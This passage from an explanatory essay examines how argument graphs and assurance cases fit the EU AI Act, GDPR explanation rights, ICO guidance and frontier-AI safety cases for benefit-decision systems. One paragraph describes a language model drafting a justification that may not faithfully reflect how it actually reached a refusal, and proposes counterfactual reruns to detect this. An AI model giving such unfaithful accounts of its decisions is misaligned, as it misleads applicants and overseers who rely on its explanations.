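| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV): a description of the design, testing and performance | The graph schema, the rules in Π and the prompt versions | Partly met |
| Logging (Article 12): automatic records of events during the system's life | The provenance record | Met, if it includes rejected drafts and faults |
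| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26): competent people who understand the system's limits and can override it | A display of assumptions and sources, and a way to override the system | Partly met |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | No measurement of errors or resistance to attack | Not met |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86): the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Claims, rules and evidence, with the model's role in the provenance record | Partly met |

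The graph is best at meeting duties about records of individual decisions. The duties it does not meet concern the system as a whole, so the office would have to meet them by testing across many cases.

An argument-graph system only partly meets the requirement for human oversight, because its interface cannot ensure that officials use it well. An official could have every control the law requires and still approve a graph in nine seconds. Under Article 14, the people in charge are expected to remain aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires the office to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

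Even the row marked "met" needs care. The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the system's purpose may call for longer. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs to show an auditor two years later.

### Does any provision require a structured argument?

No provision of the AI Act requires an argument graph. Article 11 comes closest. It requires the documentation to "demonstrate" that the system meets the requirements and to give authorities the information they need to assess this in a clear and comprehensive form. Annex IV also requires the provider to describe the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions. A provider could meet these requirements in ordinary prose. An authority could object that the documents fail to demonstrate compliance, but not that they lack claims, warrants or a diagram.

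An assurance case could still organise the documents well. Its top-level claim might be that the drafting system is fit to help decide housing-benefit applications. Subclaims would cover its error rate, the treatment of different groups and the officials' training, each with test results as evidence. This case, which Moghaddam does not propose, would be separate from the graphs for individual applicants and could address the rows that those graphs leave unmet.

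The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice must justify in writing why a model's most serious risks are acceptable and state when that justification would no longer hold. This is closer to an assurance case than anything in the rules for benefit systems, but the code does not prescribe a structure for the argument.

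### The right to an explanation

Applicants have two relevant rights under EU law. One is in Article 86 of the AI Act. When a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects someone, it entitles them to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies benefit systems as high-risk has been postponed, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

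Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

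The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

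An argument graph makes part of this easy. If the applicant's mean income is €1,620, the office can tell her that the limit is €1,600 and that she would have met the income requirement with €20 less a month. She does not need to see the full graph, which for most people would probably be the kind of detailed description that the Court considered inadequate.

The requirement expressed by "actually" is harder to meet. If a fixed rule compares her income with the limit and determines the outcome, the graph describes the procedure that the office applied. If a language model recommended refusal and then drafted the graph, the graph may justify the refusal correctly without accurately describing how her data led to it. Building on the Court's suggestion about different data, the office could test this by rerunning the system with an altered income and checking that the result changes as the graph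 implies.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it depends on how much the official contributes. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, however, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right probably doesn't cover a decision by an official who reads the file and reaches her own conclusion, but it may still cover decisions by an official who approves every draft. Article 86 avoids part of this problem because it does not require a decision to be fully automated.

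### The UK regulator's guidance

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends assurance cases for AI in its guidance on how organisations can explain AI decisions. The ICO's *Annexe 5* starts these cases from broad goals such as fairness, safety and responsibility. One example fairness claim is that the quantity a model predicts does not reflect structural bias or discrimination. The developer has to argue how the design process prevented this and provide records showing that the work took place.

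The guidance is advisory, so an organisation can comply with the law without writing an assurance case. It also concerns the process of building and running a system, so it fits the system-wide case described above better than it fits a graph of one applicant's income.

Two of its suggestions would suit a housing office. The office could ask suppliers for an assurance case before it buys a system, so that they have to show their evidence while the office can still choose another product. It could also prepare a plain summary for applicants and the full argument for auditors, with confidential evidence in a store that only auditors can open. The ICO expects the everyday reasoning in assurance cases to make them easier for people without technical training to understand. It cites no test of this, and some safety cases run to 500 pages, so these readers would probably have to rely mainly on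 the summary.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and governments have also taken up safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. These commitments and research plans do not give a regulator the power to refuse permission, as the regime for oil platforms does. Outside reviewers who examined DeepMind's published case could not establish whether it had informed a real decision.

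Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that this work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. Most of the published cases try to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found a dangerous ability. Aircraft engineers would not accept that reasoning. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is only a small part of the argument for its safety.

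They also found that one published template lacks a warrant. It supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument to explain why that evidence is enough. Core GSN and Moghaddam's graph both allow this omission.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established practice a safety case is a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development, and that the criticism therefore applies to the version AI developers have adopted.

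Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, are less confident that the older methods carry over to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training. A supplier may also update the model without the consent of the organisation that uses it, so the system in use may no longer be the one that passed the assessment. Both papers can be right, because careful decisions during development would strengthen a case but cannot replace tests for abilities that nobody planned.

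Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates and three tools: a builder that helps developers write the case, a validator for government bodies or accredited assessors, and a registry that stores approved cases so that oversight bodies can compare them. Their validator would have a wider task than Moghaddam's, checking completeness, consistency, whether the evidence is authentic, and whether safety measures still work. A fixed program could do only some of these checks. They apply the approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which is closer to a benefit decision than most work on frontier models is.
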